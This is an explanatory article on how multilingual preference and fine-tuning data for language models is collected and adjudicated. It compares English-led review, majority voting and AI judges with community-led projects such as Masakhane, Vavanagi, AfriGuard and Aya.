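# Collecting AI training data with language communities instead of judging it by a dominant language's standard

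## How a dominant language comes to settle multilingual feedback

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from large amounts of text and then from human feedback. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, or say which of two answers is better, and developers use this feedback to shape how the model behaves. The same model usually serves speakers of many languages, who do not always agree about what is helpful, rude or dangerous, so someone has to decide whose judgement goes into the training data.

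Developers commonly let one language, usually English, settle disagreements about data in other languages. They write the rules in English, translate the material into English so that more people can judge it, or send hard cases to English-speaking reviewers. These are all forms of dominant-language adjudication. Another solution is the pooled majority vote, which takes the most common label among all annotators, whatever language they speak. Groups such as Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, and Aya, a volunteer project that collected training examples in many languages, have instead tried having speakers of a language write its data and have a say in the rules.

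### From a judgement to a training signal

Training on feedback usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Writing answers is slow, and imitation teaches the model little about what to avoid. So the developer next generates two answers to the same prompt and asks an annotator which is better. The two answers and the annotator's label make a preference pair.

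A preference pair records only that answer A beat answer B. To score answers that nobody has compared, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It is trained to fit the annotators' choices, with the probability that A beats B set to 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning; a one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to a frozen copy of the model.

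Both routes depend on the label and usually leave out the disagreement behind it. If three annotators found an answer abusive and seven found it harmless, the model typically receives only the label "harmless".

### Where the dominant language enters

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which native speakers did much of the work, but GPT-4, then a leading model, supplied every preference label. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts, translated them into English and marked each harm as universal or specific to certain cultures. The team took 100 of these prompts per language, had a model generate more from them, had two models answer, and used GPT-4 to choose the better answer. For everyday questions, the team drew 10,000 examples from an English preference dataset, machine-translated the preferred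 answers, generated a rival answer in each language and again used GPT-4 to choose.

A dominant language can also shape feedback earlier, through written guidelines, and the best public record of this comes from content moderation. Meta stated in 2021 that its moderators are all fluent in English and work from internal guidelines in English, with supplementary lists of local terms. Meta was responding to a case in which a moderation decision was also a training label. According to the *Myanmar bot* decision of the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, Facebook had sampled a Burmese post to train a classifier, an automated filter that learns from examples. The post cursed "ta-yote", a word that can mean either China or the Chinese people. Four reviewers judged the post or a reshared copy of it to be hate speech. Two Burmese translators consulted by the Board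 said the post unambiguously targeted the Chinese state, which the rules allowed people to attack.

All four reviewers belonged to Facebook's Burmese team, but employing speakers of a language does not by itself let them make the decision. Facebook's policy treated the phrase as aimed at people unless the user made clear that it meant only the country, because intent is hard to establish at scale. The public rules did not mention this default.

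Pivot translation means translating an item into a dominant language so that people who cannot read the original can judge it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models correct users' factual errors, used a careful version. Ten annotators, two native speakers for each of five languages, marked phrases in 1,000 lines of model output. Because training ten people from scratch would have taken too long, those working in German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba first saw labels that the lead annotator had put on an English machine translation, and could then change them on the original. They sometimes did. Both German annotators, for example, refused to count the words translated as "vivid" and "practical" as praise. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, reached 0.87 in Hindi and 0.89 in Yoruba, against 0.82 in English. Some of this agreement probably comes from the shared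 starting point, since two people who begin with the same labels tend to end with similar ones. When native speakers cannot change the labels, as they could here, the English reader's judgment is final.

Projects differ in how they handle disagreement that remains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, required three to five annotators per sample, and those working on its multilingual part had to be fluent in the language. Samples were excluded from reward-model training if even the three closest ratings were far apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This rule favours no language, but a word that speakers from different regions judge differently is the kind of item it excludes. Meta's treatment of slurs comes closer to central review. *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, a Meta page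 about an Arabic post that reclaimed insults against effeminate men, explains that regional teams research a word and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing it before policy teams review the proposal. Content can also go to the wrong people before any review begins. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists for *Think Outside the Data*, and one industry practitioner said that their company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they did not understand.

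The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish how they resolve disputes between readers of different languages. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing an analysis by Chalkidis, reports that after 2022 the major models came with almost no information about annotators' backgrounds or training. Research groups share their methods more openly than their data. *CAPO* (2025) lists four papers on building multilingual preference datasets, including one by Aakanksha and colleagues, and notes that none of the datasets is public. It is therefore hard to tell how typical the documented cases are.

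Majority voting is easier to find. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison, whose official labels follow the majority. This is reasonable when raters differ by chance or carelessness, but in a multilingual pool the outcome depends on how many raters each language has, and those numbers are uneven. According to *mR3* (2025), a public set of about 140,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, spans 126 languages. English makes up 52%, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%, and the other 122 languages share roughly a quarter. Visitors vote on their own conversations, so English speakers don't outvote Urdu speakers on Urdu answers. The imbalance matters later, when a single reward model is trained on all the votes together.

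### When an AI judge labels every language

AI is the cheapest judge, and for some languages there is good evidence for using it. *TaP* (2025) had three native Chinese speakers, all doctoral students, label 300 pairs. They agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and AI annotators agreed with them about as often, in one case 90%. A developer working only in Chinese could reasonably ask what human labels would add.

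The results are worse across several languages. Aakanksha and colleagues had GPT-4 and native speakers of six languages judge whether models' answers were harmful. For the model before safety training, GPT-4 called 30.8% of answers harmful, while the native speakers called 56.7% harmful. They agreed on about two answers in three. The paper presents its results as support for using GPT-4 as a judge. That is right for ranking models, because GPT-4 and the native speakers put the four tested models in the same order. But GPT-4 understated how much harm there was, since its figure for the model before safety training was little more than half the native speakers' figure.

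A model judge's verdict can also change when the same answers are translated. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) took 419 pairs of English answers with known winners, had a model translate them into Chinese and into a Chinese–English mixture, and gave all versions to four judges. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed, and every judge was most accurate in English. All four were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may well be more consistent. Yin also asked the judges to compare an English answer with its own Chinese translation. They mostly declared a tie, but when they chose, they picked the Chinese version more often. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), however, found that some judges almost always preferred the English answer when the question was in another language. A bias towards English answers therefore seems to depend on the judge.

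Training a judge on several languages partly remedies that loss. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge trained only on English data had scores that correlated with the reference scores at 0.838 in English but 0.586 in Basque. Training on several languages raised the Basque figure to 0.760 and slightly lowered the English one. Asking the same judge in several languages and counting votes works less well. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found the results unstable and, on two benchmarks, substantially worse than the single judge's.

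In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the best AI judge predicted human preferences in Urdu, the language of the example below, with a macro-F1 of 54.8 out of 100. This score gives each possible verdict equal weight. Urdu was one of the better languages in that test and English scored low, so unreliable judging isn't limited to small languages. Still, few users check how reliable their judges are. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges across several languages or in languages with little data. Eight didn't compare the judge with any human or reference labels, and others did so only in English, where the check was least necessary.

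### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, an Urdu message calls a person a dog, which is a strong insult in Urdu. Of the ten raters who label it, seven cannot read Urdu and mark it as mild after seeing an English translation. The other three speak Urdu, read the original and mark it as abusive.

| Who votes | Mild | Abusive | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten raters | 7 | 3 | Mild |
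| Urdu speakers only | 0 | 3 | Abusive |

The seven raters who read the English translation probably judged it correctly, but the three Urdu speakers judged the Urdu sentence, so the pooled vote combines answers to two different questions. Adding raters in the same proportion would not help, since a vote of 70 to 30 gives the same label and only makes it look more certain. It would take eight Urdu speakers to outvote the seven who read the translation.

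Suppose the message is one of two replies a chatbot has drafted for a user, and the other contains no insult. Raters who think the insult is mild may well prefer the insulting draft because it is livelier. The reward model then learns from that preference to score similar Urdu replies higher, and the language model learns to write more of them.

This happens with real words. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that "dawg" is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya, and that an automated toxicity scorer applied the American meaning. The annotation guidelines of Aakanksha and colleagues give the example of a mother asking about her "little monkey", a phrase that is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian. The vote among Urdu speakers guarantees only that everyone voting has read the message. Three people are a small sample, they may all come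 from the same city, and friends may use the word as a joke.

### The case for one standard

Developers have good reasons to keep returning to a single rulebook. It makes results comparable across languages. If Urdu and English raters use different definitions of abuse, and they flag 5% of a model's answers in Urdu and 2% in English, nobody can tell whether the model is worse in Urdu or the Urdu definition is wider. A single rulebook is also easier to audit. An outside examiner can read one set of rules and test decisions against it, while fifty sets in fifty languages need fifty competent readers, and one set can drift for years before anyone notices.

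Meta made a practical version of this argument when it refused the Oversight Board's recommendation to translate its internal rules into the Arabic dialects that moderators use. The Board wanted moderators to wrongly remove fewer posts. Meta replied that its guidance changes constantly and that translations could lag behind or mislead. This is a fair objection to translation, although by keeping separate slur lists for different markets, Meta concedes that one list cannot serve everywhere.

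The most serious argument for a common standard is that it can protect minorities from prejudiced raters. Speakers of a language are not neutral, especially about the minorities among them. The prompts that Aakanksha and colleagues collected include a Filipino one asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group, should not receive an education, and a Hindi one asking how to threaten Dalits into leaving school. Raters who share the prejudice could approve such content, and a common rule against attacks on ethnicity or caste would stop them. Much serious harm can also be recognized without local knowledge. For instructions on building a bomb, separate Urdu and English standards would add expense and probably change nothing. The native speakers in that project marked 66% of their prompts as harmful everywhere, ranging from 51% in Filipino to 81% in Arabic. These shares are rough, because they depend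 on what people chose to write and because, according to the project's guidelines, many submissions confused universal harms with local ones.

Applying the same rule to everyone can still protect people unequally if the system applying it handles some languages badly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested how well five open moderation systems distinguish harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three authors work for a vendor in this field, though the comparison uses public test suites.

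The remaining argument for a single standard is that it saves money and time, and this often decides the matter. A judge model can label thousands of pairs through an API. A Quechua researcher told Shahid and colleagues that annotation takes months because the annotators are volunteers and it would be unfair to rush them. A single standard therefore works best when the harm is obvious in any language or when a developer needs one common measure, but it works poorly when the label depends on what a word means to the people who use it.

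### The three components of the alternative

Community-led collection puts speakers of a language in charge of its data. They write prompts and answers, compare answers in the original language, and settle their own disputes. In the constructed case, everyone who labels the message can therefore read it.

Annotators also need guidelines adapted to their language, which means rewriting the rules, categories and examples instead of just translating them. If an English guideline gives "dog" as an example of a mild insult, even careful Urdu speakers who follow an accurate translation will mislabel the word, because it is a stronger insult in Urdu.

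In training, a language-conditioned reward model scores an answer based explicitly on the language or community the answer is judged for, so calling someone a dog can lower the score a lot in Urdu but only a little in English. If the developer instead trains an ordinary reward model on all the data together, even correct Urdu labels can have little effect because English examples so heavily outnumber them.

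## Masakhane and how much of the work speakers control

A project that wants speakers of a language to take charge of its data must first decide which parts of the work they will control. They can supply the data, choose the task, write the rules, judge the results or own what the project produces, and a project can offer some of these roles without the rest. An Urdu speaker who labels messages under somebody else's definition of abuse is supplying data, and she has a say in the rules only if the project will change the definition when she objects.

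### Degrees of participation

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes a scale of participation from environmental health research. At the lowest level, crowd-sourcing, participants only collect data. At the highest, extreme citizen science, they also help define the problem, analyse the data and interpret the results. The scale doesn't cover who owns the data, so a project could reach the highest level and still hand all its data to a company.

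In *Vavanagi*, Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) also consider ownership, asking who started a project, who shapes its goals and methods, who runs it from day to day, and who controls the data. Outsiders who start a project tend to keep control of its design and then its daily operation, so the answers are usually correlated. The paper sorts projects into five levels.

| Level | What the community does | Languages of the projects placed there |
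|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives advice, for example before the launch | None listed |
| 2 | Supplies data or feedback while outsiders plan and run the work | Aromanian, Khinalug |
| 3 | Runs the daily work on a design from outside | Meher and Woirata |
| 4 | Substantially reshapes a project that outsiders started or helped to start | Tsuut'ina, Ladin, Nafsan |
| 5 | Starts, designs, runs and governs the project | Hula |

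The level 5 example is the paper's own project, Vavanagi, a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Members of a WhatsApp group about Hula were discussing whether AI could speed up a long-running Bible translation, and one member with a technical background used AI coding tools to build a site for collecting translations. An administrator loads English sentences, translators submit Hula versions in writing or speech, and reviewers comment on the weak ones for improvement. The reviewers already ran the WhatsApp group, so the project did not need to set up a new authority. The 77 translators and four reviewers produced 12,124 sentence pairs.

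The reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt. Olewale and colleagues take this as a sign that translators and reviewers share a standard. They may be right, but the sentences had a median length of eight words and were probably easy. All of them were also translated from English, so a Hula translator controls the wording but not the content.

Five people make the final decisions at Vavanagi, which is normal for a small project, but calling them "the community" overstates how widely control is shared. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, warn that this word can hide differences of power. The people whom participatory projects miss are typically the worst-off, who may read poorly, have no spare time or lack the right contacts. The paper also cites Sherry Arnstein, known for her 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, who objected that if power stays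 where it was, participation mainly helps the powerful claim that they considered everybody. For feedback data, a practical test is whose view prevails when the speakers and the developer disagree.

### The people missing from African machine translation

Masakhane began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine learning researchers, as a volunteer effort to build machine translation for African languages. An early paper, *Masakhane* (2020), lists its authors in random order after the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic and stands for the whole community. The founders wanted to build datasets and a network of researchers, and also to learn how to run distributed research that people elsewhere could copy.

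Nekoto and colleagues begin by listing the people that translation research needs. Content creators write texts, translators translate them, and curators choose and check what goes into a dataset. Language technologists then train the models, and evaluators judge the output. Stakeholders are the people whom the system affects and who create the demand for it. English–French translation has people in all of these roles, and each group helps the others, since more text makes better systems, which people use to produce more translations.

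For many African languages, this chain breaks in several places. Some writers have no suitable keyboard. Curators who can't read a language miss sentence pairs that don't match, and evaluators who can't read it rely on automatic scores. Technologists are also scarce. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the field's five major conferences were African institutions. In May 2020, Igbo, with 27 million speakers, had fewer than 1,500 Wikipedia articles, and Luo, with over four million, had none.

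A developer who pays strangers to translate more sentences therefore fills only one of the roles. The paper proposes filling every role with people who speak the language or come from where it is spoken. Where such people can't be found, it proposes arranging for others to pass on their knowledge.

### Open entry and voted agendas

Masakhane recruited at the Indaba, at meetups and universities, and then through Twitter, workshops and the press. It set no entry requirements, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to university and requiring degrees would have excluded many of the speakers it needed. It also did not assign fixed roles. Someone might join to translate teaching material into their own language, learn from a tutorial how to train a model, and later tell content creators which texts were still missing.

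The community worked online through Slack, GitHub and weekly video meetings. It published its notes so that members who missed a meeting could keep up, and members voted on the agendas of meetings and reading groups. Tutorials showed newcomers how to train a translation model in Google Colab, a service that runs code in a web browser. Researchers from other continents could also join. Members with more technical experience guided beginners and learned from them about the languages and the people who would use the systems.

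Birhane and colleagues use Masakhane as a case study and count it as empowerment because members could shape the project as well as contribute to it, and had places to raise objections or veto something. Masakhane belongs near the top of the scale that runs from crowd-sourcing up to extreme citizen science.

### What the members produced

*Lanfrica* (2020), which describes a related project to catalogue African translation research, reports that Masakhane had 144 participants from 17 African countries and two countries elsewhere. By the time of the main study, Masakhane had grown to over 400 people from at least 20 countries. Far fewer people did the central work, as in most volunteer projects. Thirty-two participants contributed the benchmarks and eleven evaluated translations.

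A benchmark here is a trained model with a published score on a fixed test, which later researchers can try to beat. Masakhane published 45 of them, covering translation from English into 32 African languages, from French into two, and into English from three. The scores use BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how many words and phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. They range from about 2, for Amharic and one of the two isiZulu models, to almost 50, for Tshivenda. The description "benchmarks for over 30 languages" is accurate, but it doesn't mean that all of those languages have usable translation.

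The team trained most of the models on JW300, a collection of texts produced by missionaries, and also used it for their main test. To check how well the models translated other material, the eleven evaluators spent ten days correcting 707 machine translations of text from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks. These translations covered nine languages, a little under a third of the total. The team then compared each model's output with the corrected version. This normally gives a higher score than a comparison with an independent translation, because the corrector starts from the model's output.

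| Language | BLEU on JW300 | BLEU against corrected COVID-19 survey | BLEU against corrected TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 | not tested |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 | not tested |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 48.9 | not tested | 60.5 |

The Igbo and Yoruba models look similar on JW300, but on the survey the Yoruba evaluator changed very little and the Igbo evaluator changed almost everything. Nekoto and colleagues trace this to the many varieties of Igbo. The training data and the model's output mixed dialects, while the evaluator had to choose one, so part of the low score reflects that choice. The Yoruba evaluator may also have been more lenient. For Hausa, two people corrected the same survey, and their sentence scores correlated at only 0.56.

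Participants without research training also started their own datasets. A Nigerian team translated its members' personal religious stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. After connecting with a technologist, a translator at South Africa's parliament made it possible to obtain parliamentary texts that were public but hard to find in internal tools. An outside buyer of training data probably wouldn't have thought to ask for most of this material. More than ten participants later published papers at conference workshops.

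### A test of feasibility

The paper presents Masakhane as an experiment to test the hypothesis that participatory research can help build machine translation for languages with little data. It measures success by the number and variety of participants, languages and outputs, and by the health of the community. Masakhane succeeded by those measures. Hundreds of people joined within a year, and the project carried out the first human evaluations of machine translation for many of the languages.

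The experiment had no comparison group, and many of the languages had no earlier published system to serve as a baseline. A developer therefore can't tell from it whether hired translators would have produced better data for the same money. Nor can a developer separate the effect of voting from that of mentoring or open entry, since everyone had all three. Some of the benefit may be hard to measure with any study design. Birhane and colleagues point out that new skills and a sense of ownership build up slowly and look like waste in a cost-benefit analysis.

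The evidence on the community's health is limited. The paper reports that 86.5% of participants said Masakhane had helped them find mentors or collaborators. That percentage matches 32 out of 37 people, and the paper gives the education and occupation of 37 people from a voluntary survey in February 2020. If the 86.5% comes from the same survey, it probably overrepresents people who were enjoying themselves.

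Those 37 were mostly undergraduates, though not all in computer science. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) praises Masakhane but calls it technologist-driven, while noting that its technologists also use what they build. It recommends that researchers talk with the wider communities before setting their goals. The criticism is fair, because a vote in a Slack group includes only people with good internet access and an interest in machine learning, and a Dendi speaker who joined had no mandate from other Dendi speakers.

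### From translation to preferences

The diagnosis of missing roles also largely applies to chatbot feedback. Working with preference data requires people to write prompts, check answers, draft guidelines, compare answers, settle disputes and test the trained model. A company that hires speakers only to compare answers includes them in one of these six jobs. Facebook's Burmese reviewers knew their language, but company policy set the default rule behind the "ta-yote" decision.

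Speakers can also prevent mistakes before any labelling starts. For MasakhaNER, a Masakhane dataset in which annotators marked names of people, places and organisations in ten languages, native speakers helped choose the news sources. According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), they steered the project away from BBC and Voice of America text in Kinyarwanda, which mixes dialects, and from the BBC's non-standard Yorùbá spelling. Anyone gathering prompts or sample answers from the web needs the same kind of advice from speakers. The survey results are also a reason to include human checks early. A reward model can do well on held-out data from its own training set and still score ordinary conversation incorrectly, much as the Dendi model did well on missionary texts and failed on the survey.

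Other parts of the method fit preference data badly, mainly because people who disagree about, say, whether a joke is rude have no source text to consult, as translation evaluators do. Who takes part therefore matters much more. Students who joined through university meetups can say whether a Hausa sentence is grammatical, but they are a poor sample of what Hausa speakers find offensive. Masakhane's evaluators also often asked family and friends which translation was most correct. In preference data, that habit would combine several opinions into one label and hide any disagreement among them.

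Masakhane also let evaluators do as much or as little as they liked. When collecting preferences, this risks annotator skew, where a few people produce most of a language's data, a problem the Aya project later had to deal with. Fluid roles also need some limits, since people who write answers shouldn't also judge them. Vavanagi is the better model here because it separates translators from reviewers. A majority vote on the agenda is harmless for choosing which language pair to try next, but it offers a minority little protection when deciding which insults count as abuse.

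The largest difference is what speakers can do with the result. In 2020 a volunteer could train a translation model in a browser, so members could control the work from data collection to the finished system. Nobody can train a leading chatbot that way. Even if speakers write every preference pair in their language, the developer decides how much weight those pairs get, unless the community adapts a smaller open model itself. Birhane and colleagues saw a similar danger that companies with more computing power could turn Masakhane's translation data into products without supporting the community. Some projects respond by keeping control of the data. Māori speakers did this with their recordings, and the African partners do it in WAXAL, a speech dataset that Google funded, according to IT-Online's *AI becomes more inclusive with African language foundations* (2026).

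### Masakhane in 2026

Masakhane now has a foundation, paid staff and large donors alongside its volunteers. The Masakhane Research Foundation, based in Kilifi, Kenya, anchors the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which aims to provide one billion Africans with useful AI tools by 2029. The foundation's board chair, Kathleen Siminyu, co-wrote the 2020 study. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), shows a commitment of just under $5 million over 40 months.

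The Hub passes money on to other groups. In January 2026 it invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages, with support from Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian development agencies FCDO and IDRC. The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026) lists three priorities: speech recognition in 18 languages, tests of how models perform in real use, and collections of images, text and speech in 40 languages. The Hub runs a second programme, LINGUA Africa, with Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation. It drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026).

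Of the 26 winners in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, 21 are based in Africa. The winning projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, and include a Luganda medical speech collection, a legal model for Somali and a tutor for Rwandan health workers. None of the project titles mentions preference data or chatbot safety.

In 2020 members voted on what to discuss and worked on whatever languages they cared about. Now the Hub and its donors set the categories, applicants propose projects within them, and, according to Microsoft, the donors took part in the selection. The new arrangement pays for work that volunteers could not have done in their spare time, and Africans who work on these languages lead the Hub, so it would be wrong to call this outside control. But a group whose language or problem doesn't fit the call for proposals is less likely to be heard than it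 was in a Slack channel.

Masakhane's best-known datasets are also mostly for tasks with checkable answers. MasakhaNER expanded to 20 languages in its second version, according to the Lacuna Fund's *2020 Awards*. Masakhane's *IrokoBench* contains reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions that people translated into 16 African languages. AfriHate, a collection of posts labelled for hate and abuse, comes closer to the judgements that chatbot feedback requires. For groups that want to build their own datasets, Masakhane's *Build African language datasets, the right way* introduces an open handbook that covers label schemes, consent forms and agreement between annotators.

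### Safety and preference data

The most relevant recent work by Masakhane members is *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset in ten African languages and English. The team recruited three native speakers and a coordinator for each African language, but the speakers did not write the prompts. The team used Grok 3, a model from the American company xAI, to generate scenarios set in the relevant countries, then two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, with answers, all in English. Google Translate translated these into the African languages, and the speakers corrected the translations.

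The speakers' power lay in checking and labelling. They rated whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic, marked prompts as safe or unsafe, and assigned one of ten categories of harm by majority vote with their coordinator. The categories came from an existing benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, two African policy documents and meetings with two experts on AI governance in Africa. AfriGuard is African-led in its initiative and management, but its content starts from English, so a single ladder of participation describes it poorly.

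Azime and colleagues had a good reason to generate the unsafe prompts, since this spared people from writing hate speech and descriptions of abuse in their own language day after day. The drawback shows in Wolof, the only language in the set from a mainly French-speaking setting. Wolof annotators found about 85% of the scenarios plausible, compared with roughly 99% or more for every other language. The team discussed disputed scenarios with the annotators, some of whom had never heard of the events in question, and looked for news articles and Facebook posts to show that such things happen. This is a sensible way to check whether a kind of fraud exists, but it wouldn't show whether a phrase is insulting.

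All three annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to an average of 98.8% of prompts, after the team had asked groups with lower agreement to review their work. Grok had written each prompt to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so this agreement is weak evidence of how speakers would judge borderline cases, where local knowledge matters most.

AfriGuard gives one answer to each prompt, so it contains no preference pairs. The closest thing to preference data with a Masakhane co-author is again about translation. In *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages*, El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat had annotators compare 4,335 pairs, each containing a machine translation and a version revised by Wikipedia editors.

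Preference pairs about safety do exist for Hausa, from a separate project. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English dataset, and human editors revised 3,000 of them. The editors fixed the grammar, adjusted the level of formality, replaced Western organisations with plausible local ones, and restored harmful meanings that the translation had softened. They also checked that the preferred answer was a proper refusal. But the English dataset had already determined which answer was preferred, so the editors were revising judgements that others had made.

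The researchers dropped copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse from their list of harms because they considered these Western concerns or of little importance in the Hausa context. AfriGuard, which also covers Hausa, keeps categories for privacy and intellectual property, and cites an African policy paper to support the privacy category. In both projects, the researchers settled the list of harms before the annotators or editors began work.

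## How Aya recruited and supported contributors

Masakhane recruited on one continent, and its volunteers mainly built translation systems. Aya was similarly open to volunteers but recruited around the world, and it collected the written examples from which a chatbot learns to answer. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, led the project and supplied the computing power. In June 2023, it invited anyone fluent in a language other than English to join, including people with no background in AI (Cohere For AI, 2023). Volunteers would write good examples in their language and review other people's.

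*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that volunteers wrote or edited 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs in 65 languages between June and December 2023, for use in supervised fine-tuning. Only about 2% of these pairs are in English, compared with 43% of OpenAssistant, an earlier volunteer dataset.

### An open call and a website

The volunteers contributed through a website built for the project, and 46% of them used it in a phone's browser. At first they could sign in only with a Discord account, and some countries block or hardly use that chat service. When the team added Google sign-in, registrations jumped in several new countries.

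By the end, 2,997 people in 119 countries had registered, 346 of them in India. According to the dataset's documentation, only 2,007 people in 110 countries contributed. Probably fewer still worked on the released examples, which had an average of just under 25 annotators in each of 65 languages. That makes about 1,600 annotators, with some people counted more than once. The average annotator contributed on only five days, usually soon after joining.

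Aya recruited contributors partly through institutions. Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance* lists partners that hosted events or publicized the project, including a computer science faculty in Malaysia, student developer clubs in India and a Rotaract club at a Sri Lankan university. Recruiting through universities and student groups probably helps explain why more than two-thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35. About 68% were men and 28.5% women. These shares cover all registered users, so the data in a language with only two or three active writers could be far more skewed.

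### What language ambassadors did and decided

Six regional leads ran the recruiting, with two each for Europe and Latin America and one each for Africa and Asia. They were volunteers and had to come from the region. Most were already active in Cohere For AI's projects or in other open research. The leads, not the contributors, selected the language ambassadors, volunteers who each recruited and supported contributors for one language. Aya had 84 ambassadors over its lifetime, all of whom had to be native speakers. Some languages had several ambassadors, while others had none.

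Aya's *Language Ambassador Guide* describes the ambassador's job mainly as outreach. It suggests writing to friends, posting on social media, making tutorials in the language and holding a demonstration every week or two. Ambassadors also watched their language's statistics, thanked contributors and challenged them to reach the next milestone. Each language had a target for the end of 2023, which the guide advised reaching by October in case something went wrong. The targets counted contributions, so an ambassador could meet them with one prolific contributor or many occasional ones.

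Ambassadors met the regional leads every week to share ideas and problems. At a separate weekly meeting, newcomers saw good and bad examples, and then everyone submitted a few entries while they could still ask questions. Many ambassadors also ran working sessions in their own language.

The ambassadors had some say over content. Singh and colleagues credit them with choosing suitable data sources and spotting problems that only a speaker would notice. The Telugu ambassador, for example, made sure that the data included as many poems as possible in the traditional *Sathakam* form, which chatbots handled badly. Contributors also objected when the coordinators classed something as a dialect that the contributors considered a language.

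Neither the guide nor the paper's description of the role gives ambassadors power to change the annotation rules or settle a dispute. All languages shared four short criteria: correct grammar and spelling, a clear instruction, a correct answer in full sentences of reasonable length, and, for new examples, no text from another language model. Each annotator followed the norms of their own speech community on matters the criteria did not cover, such as how formally to address the reader in Yoruba or Japanese. The paper describes a tie-break for a different task, in which two reviewers chose English test prompts that would make sense across cultures and a third decided when they disagreed.

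Ambassadors therefore worked more as organisers than as language leads, who are native speakers responsible for the quality of one language's annotations. Aya probably belongs at level 3 on the five-level scale of Olewale and colleagues, where speakers run the daily work but the design comes from outside. For example, the team had planned for the 101 languages that mT5, an existing multilingual model, could handle, which did not include Wolof. Wolof speakers contributed so much that the team added the language to the dataset anyway. But the first Aya model was built on mT5, and according to *Aya Model* (2024), Wolof had to be left out of its training.

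### Writing, editing and rating

Contributors could do three tasks. In original annotation, they wrote a new prompt and its answer, ideally about their own culture, history or region. In re-annotation, they gave an existing pair a thumbs up or down and edited it if it needed improvement. In annotation feedback, they compared an edited pair with the earlier version and rated the edit from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning no noticeable difference. Anyone who gave less than a 5 could improve the pair further and explain the rating in a text box.

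The team loaded the site with about a million pairs machine-translated from existing datasets so that newcomers would have something to edit. Few of these pairs ended up in the final data.

| Origin of the released examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 | 68% |
| Edits of examples written from scratch | 43,641 | 21% |
| Edits of existing datasets turned into prompts with templates | 11,013 | 5% |
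| Edits of machine translations | 7,757 | 4% |
| Edits of xP3, an older multilingual collection | 2,859 | 1% |

Most of the content therefore began with a speaker of the language, whereas AfriGuard's speakers corrected text that had started in English. However, the total counts some examples twice, because the team released every edit that changed at least five characters and also kept the original. These edited versions make up more than a fifth of the dataset.

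Keeping both versions also meant that some disagreements didn't need to be settled. If one Igbo speaker rewrote another's answer, the new version was added to the dataset as another entry. This works for sample answers because a question can have several good ones.

The peer ratings suggest that the originals were good. Their average approval rate was about 81%, against about 50% for xP3. But the voters were largely the same volunteers who had written the originals, and in the feedback task the site showed reviewers the name of the person who had made each edit. Giving a low rating can be awkward in a language with four or five active people, who may well chat every week.

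### Points and the Aya Score

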